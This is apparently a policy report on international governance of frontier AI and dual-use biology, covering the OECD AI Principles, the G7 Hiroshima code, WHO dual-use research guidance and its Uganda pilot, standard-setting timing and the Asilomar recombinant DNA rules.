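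These additions are still very general. The Recommendation does not mention biological weapons, name any dangerous capability or specify what test a model should pass before release. A government could adhere to it and require nothing specific of companies that build *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. When the OECD surveyed adherents in December 2023, some said the main difficulty was turning such broad principles into practical measures, and one said more work was needed on whether the principles were effective against the risks of frontier systems. The survey was small, with seventeen respondents answering the question about the opportunities of generative AI and seven answering the one about its risks.

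### The Hiroshima code of conduct

In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, published a more specific text, a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code is named after Hiroshima, where Japan had hosted the G7 summit that May. Its 11 actions include testing systems before and after release, sharing information about incidents and protecting models from theft. Under the code, developers should pay attention to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as AI making it easier to develop weapons, and to the risk of models copying themselves.

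The OECD runs the reporting framework for the code, which opened in February 2025. The framework's purpose is to make companies' safety measures easier to see and compare, according to the OECD, and to spread good practices. Organisations fill in a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers. The questions cover seven areas:

- identifying and evaluating risks;
- managing risks and securing information;
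- publishing information about advanced systems;
- internal governance and the handling of incidents;
- marking AI-generated content and tracing its origin;
- research on safety and on risks to society;
- using AI for wider human benefit.

Companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI promised at the launch to take part. The OECD's first review, in September 2025, covered reports from 20 organisations. Many described adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Tools for marking AI-generated content were less common outside the largest companies.

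The reports are useful for comparing companies, but they are weak evidence that the code works. Organisations choose whether to take part and describe their own practices without an outside audit. Several of the largest developers had published safety policies before the framework opened, so they may already have been doing the testing for dangerous capabilities that they report.

### How much influence did the OECD have?

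The OECD argues that its Principles have been influential partly by counting national strategies and policies. Only a few countries had a national AI strategy in 2017, and by January 2024, 41 of the 46 adherents had one. The OECD's database then contained 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, sorted by principle. The OECD treats the adherents' initiatives as evidence that they are implementing the Recommendation. But the database lists a government's AI research funding under the principle on research investment whether or not the Recommendation influenced that funding. AI also became far more important to governments in those years, and most would probably have written strategies without the OECD.

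Direct acknowledgements are better evidence. NIST states that it adapted the definition in its AI risk management framework from the OECD's 2019 text and an ISO standard. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye told the OECD that their national strategies draw on the principles. The Australian Government Architecture's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which is guidance for government agencies, uses the OECD's 2023 definition word for word. These officials clearly worked from the OECD's text, although they might have adopted similar policies without it.

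Shared themes such as transparency and accountability are weaker evidence of influence, because many groups were writing AI principles at the time. The Partnership on AI had published its tenets in 2016, and the European Commission's expert group issued ethics guidelines in April 2019, a month before the OECD's ministers met. Two Commission officials also sat on the OECD's expert group, so ideas could have passed between the Commission and the OECD in either direction.

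The EU AI Act took most of the wording of its definition of AI from the OECD. The Commission had first proposed to regulate "software" made with any of a list of techniques, but the final Act covers any "machine-based system" that infers how to produce outputs. The Act's ban on certain uses, its detailed duties for high-risk systems and its fines have no counterpart in the Recommendation. The EU would very likely have regulated AI without the OECD, using a somewhat different definition.

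In the United States, the definition has stayed in use even though Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety on returning to office. Walker notes in the collection by Custis and colleagues that the two presidents used the definition in the 2020 Act in six executive orders on AI between 2023 and 2025. Colorado's AI law of May 2024 closely follows the OECD's 2023 wording, while the 2020 Act still has the 2019 version. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office instead uses a definition from a 2018 defence law.

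## How does the WHO set norms for dual-use research?

The WHO has hardly used its legal powers on dual-use research. Its main text on the subject, published in September 2022, is advice that its staff wrote with outside experts. Governments did not vote on it and do not have to follow it. In 2024 the member states adopted a resolution on the related subject of laboratory safety and security, which is also not binding.

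### The WHO's legal powers

The WHO's constitution gives the World Health Assembly three instruments. The secretariat, meaning the organisation's staff, can also publish guidance without a vote.

| Form | What it can cover | How it passes | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Any matter within the WHO's competence | Two-thirds of members present and voting | States that ratify it |
| Regulations | Five listed subjects | A simple majority | Every member that does not reject them in time |
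| Recommendation | Any matter within the WHO's competence | A simple majority | Nobody |
| Secretariat guidance | Technical subjects in the WHO's programme | No vote by members | Nobody |

In practice the Assembly adopts most texts by consensus. After it adopts a treaty, each member has 18 months to accept it or explain why not. Regulations can cover the international spread of disease, the naming of diseases, diagnostic standards, and the safety, purity, labeling and advertising of medicines in international trade. A member can reject regulations or accept them with reservations. In July 2025, the United States rejected amendments to the International Health Regulations, the WHO's main rules on outbreaks.

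The International Health Regulations require a government to notify the WHO of a laboratory leak that could become an international emergency. But this duty begins only after a leak, and the regulations have no rules on which experiments a government should permit.

A government could argue that a regulation on dangerous experiments would help prevent the international spread of disease and so fall within the list. Nearly 200 states would struggle to agree on one, because some have detailed controls on research and many have no relevant law. Guidance avoids that negotiation, and the secretariat can revise it as the science changes. Its disadvantage is that, unlike an OECD Recommendation, it carries no commitment from governments.

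### How the WHO drafted its 2022 framework

Work on the WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) began in 2020 with three discussions among scientific academies, journal editors and research funders. In March 2021 the WHO held a meeting on the framework's scope and terms, then set up working groups on values, on tools for managing risk, and on education. After a second meeting that September it added two groups, one to write a glossary and combine the earlier results, and the other to write scenarios to test the framework. An interim summary, the WHO's *Towards a global guidance framework for the responsible use of life sciences* (2022), lists four groups, but the final text lists all five.

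The public had three weeks in early 2022 to comment on a draft, and three outside experts reviewed it. The working groups had 46 members, from countries including Algeria, China, India, Iran, South Africa and the United States, but none worked for a company that makes DNA or AI models. A few members did much of the work. Malcolm Dando of the University of Bradford sat in all five groups, and Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, Anita Cicero of Johns Hopkins University and James Revill of the UN's disarmament research institute shared the job of rapporteur. The draft needed only the secretariat's approval, whereas at ISO it would have had to pass a vote of national bodies.

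### What the framework contains

The framework deals with accidents and deliberate misuse together as "biorisk management", which comprises biosafety, laboratory biosecurity and the oversight of dual-use research. It also covers harm that nobody intended or foresaw, as when researchers trying to control mice as pests made the mousepox virus more virulent. The WHO's previous guidance, from 2010, concentrated on infectious agents and toxins, while the 2022 text extends to fields such as neuroscience and synthetic biology.

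The core of the text is a set of nine values and principles, including social justice and fairness to future generations, and a list of tools that runs from laws to codes of ethics and training. The WHO describes roles for ten kinds of organisation or person and provides checklists for seven of them. Standards bodies such as ISO have a role but no checklist. According to the interim summary and the WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026), the main requests are these:

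- Governments should introduce and enforce policies on biorisk, pay for training, and reassess their national strategy regularly.
- Laboratories and research institutions should assess how dangerous and transmissible an organism is and how someone could misuse the work. They can also set up a board to review dual-use research and appoint biosafety officers.
- Funders should promote biosafety and biosecurity at every stage of research, starting with the grant application.
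- Publishers should make biorisk management part of how they handle papers.

The WHO did not want the framework to prescribe rules or set detailed standards, so the text has no list of forbidden experiments and no level of risk above which a project must stop. A government with no rules can use it as a starting point, but two governments could follow the framework and reach opposite decisions about the same experiment.

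### A worked example

The framework's annex has seven scenarios, the longest of which is about synthetic DNA. The interim summary has three shorter ones, and one shows how a project can pass through several parties without anyone checking for misuse.

Dr Naqvi and Dr Tapia work in different countries and study diseases that pass from animals to people. Dr Naqvi's team has thorough procedures for collecting viruses safely and monitoring staff for exposure. When Dr Tapia asks for influenza samples, Dr Naqvi refuses to ship them because of the risks in transit and invites him to do the experiments in her laboratory. He sends a postdoctoral researcher, Dr Davis, who develops a new method there for genetically manipulating influenza and submits a paper to a leading journal. The managing editor cannot tell whether the paper contains information that someone could misuse.

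The WHO follows the story with questions that it leaves unanswered: how the editor should decide, who should review the manuscript, what training a laboratory should give its visitors, and whether it should vet collaborators.

Dr Naqvi has covered two of the framework's three parts. She has dealt with biosafety by training her team, and she has limited access to the samples by keeping them. But nobody has asked how someone could misuse a new method. A review board could have asked before Dr Davis started, and again when the unexpected method appeared, since the WHO advises reviewing safeguards whenever a project produces unexpected findings. The editor comes in too late to stop the work, and can at most delay publication or remove details. If the journal refuses the paper, Dr Davis can send it to another or post it online himself.

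The editor also has no international standard for weighing the risks and benefits of dual-use research, as the WHO acknowledges. The scenario is good teaching material, but the framework does not specify whether the editor should publish.

### The 2024 resolution

The WHO appointed an advisory group on dual-use research, which first met in January 2024. Its 20 members serve for two years in a personal capacity, according to the WHO's *Technical Advisory Group on the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences*. At least four of them had helped write the framework. The group can recommend priorities to the WHO, but it has no authority over governments or laboratories.

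The IFBA, an international federation of biosafety associations, reports that the World Health Assembly adopted a resolution on laboratory biological risk on 31 May 2024. The draft sent to the Assembly, printed in the WHO's *Extracts from document EB154/2024/REC/1* (2024), called on governments to adopt national strategies for laboratory safety and security, train staff, and align their laws with international standards "as appropriate". It also asked the WHO's Director-General to convene talks on common baselines for assessing laboratories and reporting incidents, and to report on progress in 2026, 2028 and 2030.

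Member states have endorsed part of what the framework covers. The draft resolution never used the term "dual-use", but a footnote defined "high-consequence research" as work that someone could misuse to cause significant harm. Most of its requests concerned how laboratories contain and guard biological material. It let each government act according to its own "context and priorities", so a government that did very little could still claim to comply.

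The WHO updated its laboratory biosecurity guidance later in 2024 and cited the resolution, according to Medical Laboratory Observer's *WHO updates laboratory biosecurity guidance*. The WHO Regional Committee for the Eastern Mediterranean's *Strengthening national laboratory biosafety and biosecurity policies and frameworks* (2025), a draft put before the region's members that September, also builds on the resolution.

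### The pilot in Uganda

The WHO published the framework and then looked for a country to try it, which reversed the usual order for a pilot norm. Uganda volunteered. The country has frequent outbreaks of dangerous diseases such as Ebola and stores the pathogens for research. An external evaluation in 2023 had found that it lacked a comprehensive law on biosafety and biosecurity.

The prime minister's office ran the pilot with WHO support. In October 2023 it surveyed 36 organisations, including universities, hospitals, drug companies and government agencies. The results are in the WHO's *Piloting of the global guidance framework* (2024):

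- 80 per cent were not familiar with the framework, a year after its publication.
- More than half reported a low understanding of dual-use research.
- 83 per cent thought that they were doing research of this kind.

The last figure is hard to interpret because many respondents had only just learned of the concept, and much of the work they described was ordinary medical research, such as studies of drug-resistant tuberculosis and trials of malaria vaccines. The organisers also chose the organisations deliberately, so the percentages do not describe Ugandan laboratories in general. The survey shows that most of these organisations had biosafety officers and physical controls on access, and that their training rarely covered misuse.

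Three workshops followed, with 160 participants in total. They confirmed that Uganda had no law or policy for overseeing dual-use research, drew up a plan for introducing the framework, and settled which part of government would lead. The science minister took responsibility, and the national science council became the technical authority. One proposal was to make the WHO's online course a condition for approving research projects, which would give the guidance some force without a new law.

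The pilot's stated purpose was to find out whether the framework was feasible and suitable for Uganda, but it did not really test that. The money covered only introducing the framework and raising awareness, and the report describes no research project reviewed under it. The WHO reports that awareness rose significantly, but the organisers did not repeat the survey, so no measurement supports this. The pilot produced political support and a clear division of responsibilities, but no evidence that any laboratory works differently.

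Malaysia began a similar process in 2026. At a workshop in Kuala Lumpur, officials, researchers and companies used a new WHO self-assessment tool to look for gaps in the country's rules, according to the WHO's *Malaysia advances responsible use of life sciences through national RULS workshop* (2026). The planned next steps include national policies on dual-use research.

### Publishers, military laboratories and AI

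The WHO has also approached groups that do not answer to health ministries. On 30 September 2025 it met major journal publishers, editors and a publisher of preprints, which are papers that scientists post before peer review. According to the WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*, some journals send worrying papers to security experts, refer hard cases to senior staff, or ask authors to declare possible misuse. But journals define dual-use research differently, and the participants recognised that authors can publish in other ways. They wanted more consistent assessments, but the meeting's main conclusions do not include a common rule.

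The questions and answers of February 2026 are meant to fill in parts of the framework, including the position of scientists who work on defence against biological weapons. The WHO considers its tools and checklists equally applicable to them. This matters because these scientists may handle very dangerous agents under military secrecy, but the checklists are voluntary and outsiders cannot check whether a secret laboratory uses them.

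The WHO has mostly described the risk from AI. The 2022 framework warns that people could misuse drug-discovery AI to identify toxic molecules, and that existing controls may not cover risks where AI and biology meet. The advisory group's remit includes expertise in AI, the 2024 laboratory guidance covers AI among other new technologies, and the publishers discussed how AI complicates their assessments. The 2026 questions and answers do not mention AI, even in the part on private companies. None of these texts sets out what an AI developer should test before releasing a model that can help with laboratory work. The WHO has a clearer role later in the process, when someone has to turn a model's output into biological material.

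### Is the WHO the right forum?

The WHO cannot inspect a laboratory without the host government's consent. In June 2025 the WHO's expert group on the origin of COVID-19 reported that China had still not shared requested information, including on biosafety conditions at laboratories in Wuhan. If the WHO could not obtain such records after a pandemic that killed millions of people, it is unlikely to get them for a routine check on dual-use research.

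The WHO is also limited by its mandate, which covers health rather than security. Defence ministries, police forces and customs services hold much of the relevant authority and do not normally report to a health ministry. The WHO tries to bring health and security bodies together. It says its advisory group on health and security met INTERPOL and the UN's disarmament office in July 2024. Uganda's plan gives roles to the defence ministry and the revenue authority. These contacts help with coordination but give the WHO no powers over security agencies.

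Money is a more immediate limit. The WHO's *Financial and administrative implications for the Secretariat of decisions proposed for adoption* (2024) put the cost of the laboratory resolution at $33.59 million over six years. For 2024–25 the WHO needed $9.17 million and had $1.49 million, or about 16 per cent. It was negotiating with a single donor for $9.8 million over four years. Canada's foreign ministry helped pay for both the framework and the Ugandan pilot, so a change in one government's priorities could halt much of this work.

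The departure of the United States, which had been the WHO's largest donor, makes the shortage worse. In January 2026, a year after giving notice, the US government announced that the withdrawal was complete. By then the remaining members had approved a budget for 2026–27 about a fifth smaller than the WHO had first proposed. American scientists can still read the guidance, and those on the advisory group serve as individuals, so they can continue to contribute to the technical work. The larger loss is political, because a country with many of the world's leading biology laboratories and AI companies no longer takes part in the Assembly's decisions or answers to the Assembly for how it carries them out.

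The main alternative to the WHO is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that bans such weapons. It has a security mandate but, like the WHO, no inspectors. In October 2025 the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) still included compliance and verification among its topics. BWC meetings bring together diplomats, whose main concern is whether states are making weapons. The WHO has offices in many countries and works with the ministries that run public laboratories. In Uganda it brought hospitals, universities and drug companies into a discussion of misuse that most of them had never had. Laboratory managers may also accept safety advice from a health agency more readily than questions from an arms-control body, which can sound like accusations.

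Better laboratory safety can also reduce misuse. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, an August 2026 report from an AI policy research organisation, argues that training, physical containment and the reporting of near misses make unauthorised work easier to notice. It proposes requiring people to hold a biosafety certificate before using AI models with high-risk biological abilities. But it treats safety measures as a foundation and calls for separate controls against deliberate attacks.

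The case for the WHO is therefore strongest for countries and laboratories that have few rules and want help. It is much weaker for a secretive military programme or a company that sees no reason to cooperate, though the weapons convention has little influence over them either. The two forums already share some people, including a member of the convention's small support unit who sat in one of the WHO's working groups alongside disarmament researchers.

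The WHO planned to evaluate the framework three to five years after publication, so between September 2025 and September 2027. A country that has tested a way of reviewing dual-use research by then could offer it as a model for the revised text. Uganda and Malaysia are candidates, but both would first have to apply the guidance to actual research projects.

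## Why does it matter who acts first?

The government, company or committee that acts first often sets the terms for everyone else, because latecomers usually gain more by adopting an existing text than by opposing it. But acting first is not always an advantage. ISO chose different container lengths from those used by the companies that pioneered container shipping, and a rule written too early can make a mistake hard to correct.

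### Early decisions are hard to reopen

An ISO committee first settles the scope and basic principles of a standard. Büthe and Mattli note that it cannot reopen a completed stage, or the technical points it settled there, unless members reject the draft outright. Suppose a proposal covers testing chatbots for inaccurate answers. A biosecurity specialist who first sees the draft at the enquiry vote can suggest better wording for those tests, but adding a test of whether chatbots help with dangerous biology would require a new vote on the scope.

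Latecomers also have to meet a higher standard of argument. According to Büthe and Mattli, committees have overruled objections made without technical reasons. The experts who wrote the first draft had no existing text to argue against. Staying involved from the first draft to the last also takes money for time and travel, which participants' employers normally pay.

### A game with two good outcomes

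Countries setting a standard all want to agree, but they prefer different standards. Suppose Country 1 prefers design A and Country 2 prefers design B, perhaps because each country's companies already make the design it prefers. Each would still rather share the other's design than have two incompatible ones. In the table, the first number in each cell is Country 1's gain and the second is Country 2's.

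| | Country 2 adopts A | Country 2 adopts B |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 adopts A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Country 1 adopts B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Game theorists call this the Battle of the Sexes, after a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. Both matching outcomes are stable because neither country can do better by changing its choice alone.

If Country 1 goes first and commits to A, for example by passing a law or equipping its factories, Country 2 can follow and gain 2, or insist on B and gain nothing, so it follows. If Country 2 goes first, B wins in the same way. The order of moves decides the outcome, even if neither design is technically better. But the commitment has to be believable. If Country 1 could easily reverse it, Country 2 might hold out for B.

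Even the second mover may be better off when one country moves first. If the countries choose at the same time and cannot predict each other, the game has an equilibrium in which each picks its favourite 60 per cent of the time. Their choices then fail to match 52 per cent of the time, and each country has an expected payoff of 1.2, less than the 2 it would get by following.

Mattli and Büthe build on this game in an earlier article, *Setting International Standards* (2003). They concede that two-by-two games are too simple to describe real standard-setting, which has many participants and often many possible strategies. In a committee, for instance, both sides can refuse to give way. The economists Farrell and Simcoe model this as a war of attrition, which can select the technically best design but causes delay when participants have a vested interest in their own. They find that it is often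 better to interrupt the contest and choose at random, or to give a neutral participant the casting vote. In the example above, a coin toss would give each country an average of 2.5.

The table applies to standards that everyone gains from sharing, such as a common format for reporting AI incidents, but not to costly safety measures. Suppose two AI companies each gain 2 if both delay a release to test for dangerous abilities, and 1 if neither does. If only one tests, it gains nothing, while its rival takes the customers and gains 3. Going first does not solve this prisoner's dilemma, because once the first company commits to testing, its rival still does better by releasing at once (3) than by testing too (2). The first company needs some other way to get its rival to test, such as a law, customers who insist on the test, or a change in what people consider acceptable.

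### Switching costs and lock-in

The payoffs also change if Country 2 has already built its industry around B. If switching would cost it more than 2, following Country 1 would leave it worse off than staying incompatible. Household plugs are an example. Büthe and Mattli explain that a common plug would remove a trade barrier and, in some countries, improve safety, but adopting one would require hundreds of millions of adapters and eventually the replacement of every wall socket.

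A government can be even more reluctant than its companies to switch to a standard set elsewhere. *Rational Incompatibility with International Product Standards* models this situation for a country that imports technology. The domestic producer has a reason to deviate from the standard, and the government may value deviation even more, because consumers would also have to pay to switch. The government would then have a motive to erect technical barriers to trade. A first mover therefore has the most influence over countries that have not yet invested in an alternative.

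The same costs can keep an inferior choice in place. Mattli and Büthe note that scientists tend to consider metric units better for calculation, yet in 1999 the American company Lockheed Martin Astronautics still used English units internally. It forgot to convert one set of figures for NASA, and the agency lost a $125 million spacecraft at Mars.

A dispute over wireless networks shows how hard it can be to displace an earlier design. In 2006 ISO's members had to choose between WAPI, a Chinese encryption method, and a method from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a US-based body whose Wi-Fi standard was already in wide use. The IEEE won the vote after intense lobbying by both sides, according to Bjørkholt (2025), in *The Politics of International Standardization*. After the vote, China could no longer force foreign companies to use WAPI in its own market. The IEEE's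 earlier start helped it win, but several countries also doubted WAPI's transparency and its compatibility with other equipment.

### How a norm spreads

An unwritten norm can spread even where following it brings no material gain. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides this process into three stages, with a tipping point between the first and the second.

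In the first stage, *emergence*, a few people try to persuade governments that a practice is wrong or that a duty exists. Finnemore and Sikkink call them norm entrepreneurs. One was Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who saw the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. Norm entrepreneurs usually work through an organisation, and its other purposes can influence the norm. At the World Bank, for example, economists resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits.

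A norm reaches its *tipping point* when enough states have adopted it. Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that this rarely happens before about a third of all states have done so. Which states adopt the norm also matters. Some are critical because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them, and others because they have moral standing, as South Africa did under Nelson Mandela.

In the second stage, the *cascade*, governments adopt the norm quickly, often with no campaign at home, because they want to look legitimate, belong and be well thought of. In the third stage, *internalisation*, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. Professional training helps because it teaches people what to value as well as how to do their work.

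Women's suffrage fits the pattern well. The Seneca Falls convention met in 1848, but only 20 states had adopted women's suffrage by 1930. About 48 more did so in the next 20 years. The ban on landmines spread much faster. About 60 states supported it by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. Britain and France, which both produced mines, had backed the ban a few months earlier, though the United States refused to join.

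A country does not have to be powerful to go first. New Zealand, Australia and Finland led on women's suffrage, and Britain and the United States followed ten to twenty years later. But many norms never reach the tipping point. Some of the campaigners who won the vote for women also ran a large international campaign against alcohol, which failed. Norms seem to do better when they are clear and specific, resemble an existing norm, and protect innocent people from bodily harm with an obvious cause. A rule against releasing an engineered virus meets all these conditions, but a rule about evaluating AI models is harder to explain because the harm is further from the act.

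The one-third figure is only a rough guide. It comes from a few norms that succeeded, and Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that scholars had no theory of why norms tip or how to predict it. The OECD's AI Principles had not reached one-third of the world's states by the end of 2023, when their 46 adherents made up less than a quarter, although the G20 had endorsed a version of them. For frontier AI, which countries join probably matters more than how many. A limit agreed by sixty governments would achieve little if the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, stayed out.

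### What companies said about being early

The best direct evidence on timing comes from a survey that Büthe and Mattli ran between September 2001 and May 2002. They questioned managers and standards experts at manufacturing companies in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The companies made chemicals, rubber and plastic products, medical devices, petroleum products, or iron and steel products. Büthe and Mattli sampled companies at random, giving those with more employees a higher chance of selection. They received 1,385 responses, a response rate of 32 per cent, about twice the usual rate for business surveys.

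| | US firms | European firms |
|---|---|---|
| Expected standards to be developed increasingly at the international level | 87% | 95% |
| Thought standards should be developed "first and foremost" there | 52% | 93% |
| Rated (early) involvement important or very important when they succeeded in influencing a standard | 73% | 79% |
| Typically heard of a new standard at the preliminary stage | under 7% | over 11% |
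| Typically knew of it by the public enquiry | under 70% | 83% |
| Sometimes or often asked their national standards body to step in | 13% | 38% |
| Sometimes or often asked a government department to step in | 9% | 14% |

Involvement was by far the most highly rated reason for success. Firms that took part more often reported getting their way more often. European firms took part more than American ones, even after Büthe and Mattli allowed for exports, switching costs and past committee work. The European firms were 6.9 percentage points more likely to be "often" involved and 11.5 points less likely to be involved rarely or never. Large firms were no more active than small ones once the researchers accounted for these other differences.

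American firms were also at a disadvantage from the first draft. They found more often than European firms that the first proposal for a standard differed from what they already did. The gap was modest, at 2.42 against 2.06 on a five-point scale where 2 meant "sometimes" and 3 "about half of the time".

The survey cannot prove that being early causes success. Companies reported on their own influence, and those that expected to win may have been more willing to send engineers. The question about involvement covered only successful attempts, so it missed the firms that came early and lost. The data are also about 25 years old and cover only standards for manufactured products, so they may not reflect the experience of a company that tests chatbots or screens DNA orders. The figures on when firms heard about new standards are more convincing, because firms were reporting a fact rather than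 explaining an outcome. At the preliminary stage, nearly nine in ten European firms had not heard of a standard that would affect them. A small group can therefore do a lot of the early work before most of the affected companies know about it.

### National institutions or national power?

Büthe and Mattli attribute the transatlantic difference to how well national institutions fit ISO's. Members do better at ISO when they get information early and present a single position. A typical European country has one main standards body, organised much like ISO, which tells companies about proposals and settles a national position. The United States had several hundred competing standards organisations, including some 300 trade and industry associations and 130 professional and scientific societies. Many relied partly on income from selling their own standards and shared what they knew about ISO's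 plans only with their members. Europe's advantage was largely a historical accident, since neither side designed its system to win at ISO.

European bodies could also draft international standards themselves. Mattli and Büthe report that, under a 1991 agreement, ISO sometimes let the European standards committee CEN lead a project. Both organisations then voted on the draft, and if both approved, the European text became an international standard without further technical discussion at ISO. ISO led most joint projects, though.

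The political scientist Stephen Krasner instead explains outcomes by the interests and relative power of states. Writing about global communications, he argued that governments were disputing which of several efficient agreements to choose, each of which favoured someone different, rather than struggling to find one that would benefit everyone. These agreements correspond to the two matching outcomes in the payoff table. In radio broadcasting, where power was unequal and states disagreed on basic principles, no common rules emerged. A powerful state could also secure the first move, or change another country's payoffs by threatening to close its own market.

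Büthe and Mattli reply that the United States and Europe were about equally powerful, so on Krasner's view their companies should have been about equally satisfied with international standards, but they were not. American firms seldom asked Congress or the Commerce Department for help. In The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy*, they add a comparison with accounting, where American institutions were the ones that fitted the international rule-maker and American interests usually prevailed. It is hard to explain by power alone why the same two powers got opposite results in the two fields.

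This is good evidence about rivals of similar strength, but much weaker evidence about what happens between a strong country and a weak one, because the survey covered only rich countries. Büthe and Mattli themselves expected experts from developing countries to play a much smaller role, for lack of money and technical staff.

### Newer evidence from ISO's records

Bjørkholt, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, built a database called StanDat from ISO's web pages and archives. It records ISO's standards, the members of its committees and how long projects took. Unlike the survey, it does not depend on what companies say about themselves. Bjørkholt used it to study what drove standard-setting at ISO between 2004 and 2021.

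To look for signs that countries promote their own technology, Bjørkholt compared the wording of a country's patents with the wording of ISO standards produced the following year. The match was closer for general-purpose technologies, such as electronics, telecommunications and information technology, which affect many industries. This is what one would expect if governments and companies try hardest where a standard will spread furthest. But the difference was small, at 0.009 on a similarity score that ranged from 0.12 to 0.3, and similar wording does not prove lobbying, because engineers in the same field may use the same terms.

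A second test measured how many pages of a standard a committee produced per day. Committees worked more slowly when their members charged each other higher tariffs and faster when more of their members were military allies. Strategic rivalry also seemed to slow the work, though this result was weaker. Differences in how countries voted at the United Nations had no effect, and differences in how democratic they were had no clear effect.

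These results weaken the claim that states hardly matter at ISO, but they do not show that powerful states get the content they want. Relations between governments may affect how fast a committee works, and national institutions affect who is ready when it starts. When a committee is slow, others can act first. For example, if a trade dispute between member countries slows a committee on AI testing, companies may settle on a method before it finishes, and the committee will then find it hard to choose another.

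### The fittings that ISO had to replace

Shipping containers show what can go wrong when a committee moves too quickly. Early container companies each used their own sizes, so one company's boxes often did not fit another's ships or trucks. ISO set up a committee in 1961, and by its second meeting it had adopted dimensions for two sizes, 10 and 20 feet long, as Commercial Motor's *Standardizing Freight Containers* reported at the time. The final standards allowed lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet. The companies that had started the business used 24 and 35 feet. Being first in the market did not win them the vote in the committee, and they faced large conversion costs.

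The corner fittings, which cranes use to lift a container, caused more trouble. After hard disputes over patents, the committee approved an American design in 1965. Bjørkholt, drawing on a history by Marc Levinson, explains that the committee had defined what the fittings looked like but not the loads they had to withstand. By February 1967 an ISO working group was recommending changes to the basic design, according to Commercial Motor's *New moves in standardization of containers* (1967). Owners had to pay millions of dollars to have new fittings welded onto thousands of containers. Commercial Motor's *NEW STANDARDS SET FOR FREIGHT CONTAINERS* reports that Britain revised its container standard and published a new one for the fittings.

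ISO was not clearly wrong to set container standards early. Some of its sizes proved uneconomic, but leasing companies invested heavily in containers because of the early standards, and the trade grew. The committee also found its mistake after less than two years, when thousands of containers needed repair. Repairs would have cost far more if it had taken ten years.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new but cannot yet foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He advised preferring decisions that people can correct later, which means that how hard a decision is to correct matters as much as when it is made.

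### When to be early in AI and biology

Acting early is safest where people already understand the hazard, gain from using the same rule, and can revise it easily. AI meets the last condition only in part. Companies can update software to meet a new standard fairly easily, and much more easily than shipowners can alter steel ships. Laws, contracts and audits are slower to change. The US AI law of 2020, for example, contains an outdated OECD definition. An early mistake about AI is therefore likely to last longer in legislation than in the models.

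A committee writing AI standards could also make much the same error as the container committee if it required developers to test for dangerous abilities before anyone knew how often the test misses them. The standard would describe the test but not what it must detect, so companies could pass without being safe. Procedural rules, such as who must test and who sees the results, are less prone to this problem, so a committee can write them sooner.

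Waiting also carries risks when a harm cannot be undone. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies. Nor can anyone recall a published method for making a virus more transmissible. In such cases, a crude early rule can be worth having if it is easy to relax.

Some biological hazards are well understood and change slowly. Smallpox will be as dangerous in 2036 as it is now, so a rule about who may handle it will not go out of date quickly. High-security laboratories are closer to the container case. They last for decades and are expensive to refit, so a mistake in a building standard would be hard to correct. Rules based on lists of known dangerous organisms or sequences fall in between. The lists will miss new designs, but a standard can require checks against a list that a separate body updates more often.

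A country or company that wants to act first can limit the risk of doing so by separating the parts of a rule that should last from those that will need revision. For AI, it could propose a full ISO standard that requires testing and put the test methods in a technical specification, which a committee can replace without reopening the standard.

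## Which early biotechnology rules became international norms, and which did not?

Three early sets of biotechnology rules became international norms. They covered experiments that combine DNA from different organisms, the quality of laboratory safety tests, and risk management in laboratories that handle pathogens. Three other efforts stalled or stayed weak: a system for verifying the ban on biological weapons, principles for scientists' codes of conduct, and a moratorium on editing genes that children would inherit. The rules that spread dealt mainly with accidents and unreliable data, and in two of the three cases a US agency could make laboratories comply before any international body acted.

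### From Asilomar to the Cartagena Protocol

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, making what they call recombinant DNA, and to grow it inside bacteria. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that most worried the group. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider writing guidelines.

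In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to end the pause. They agreed to match each experiment's containment to its estimated risk, on a four-step scale from minimal to high, and to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. They ruled out a few experiments for the time being, such as growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make a harmful product.

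An NIH advisory committee met the day after the conference ended, and the agency issued its guidelines in June 1976. They turned the Asilomar scale into four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and kept the ten-litre limit for harmful products. An institution that broke the rules could lose its NIH funding. Companies without NIH grants were exempt, though many said they would comply. According to ORF Middle East, the biosafety levels that laboratories use worldwide come partly from Asilomar.

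The feared accidents did not happen, and the NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978 and several more times by the early 1980s. It could do so quickly because Congress had debated more than a dozen bills on the subject but passed none. The guidelines are a good example of the crude but reversible early rule described in the previous section.

By then companies wanted to grow engineered bacteria in industrial tanks. The OECD convened government experts in 1983, and in July 1986 its Council adopted a Recommendation based on their report, *Recombinant DNA Safety Considerations*. The report allowed large-scale production under ordinary good industrial practice if the host organism was harmless, was free of contaminating agents, and had either a long record of safe industrial use or built-in limits on its survival outside the tank. For releases into the environment, the experts advised judging each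 case separately and moving step by step from the laboratory to small field trials. They saw no scientific basis for special laws on recombinant DNA.

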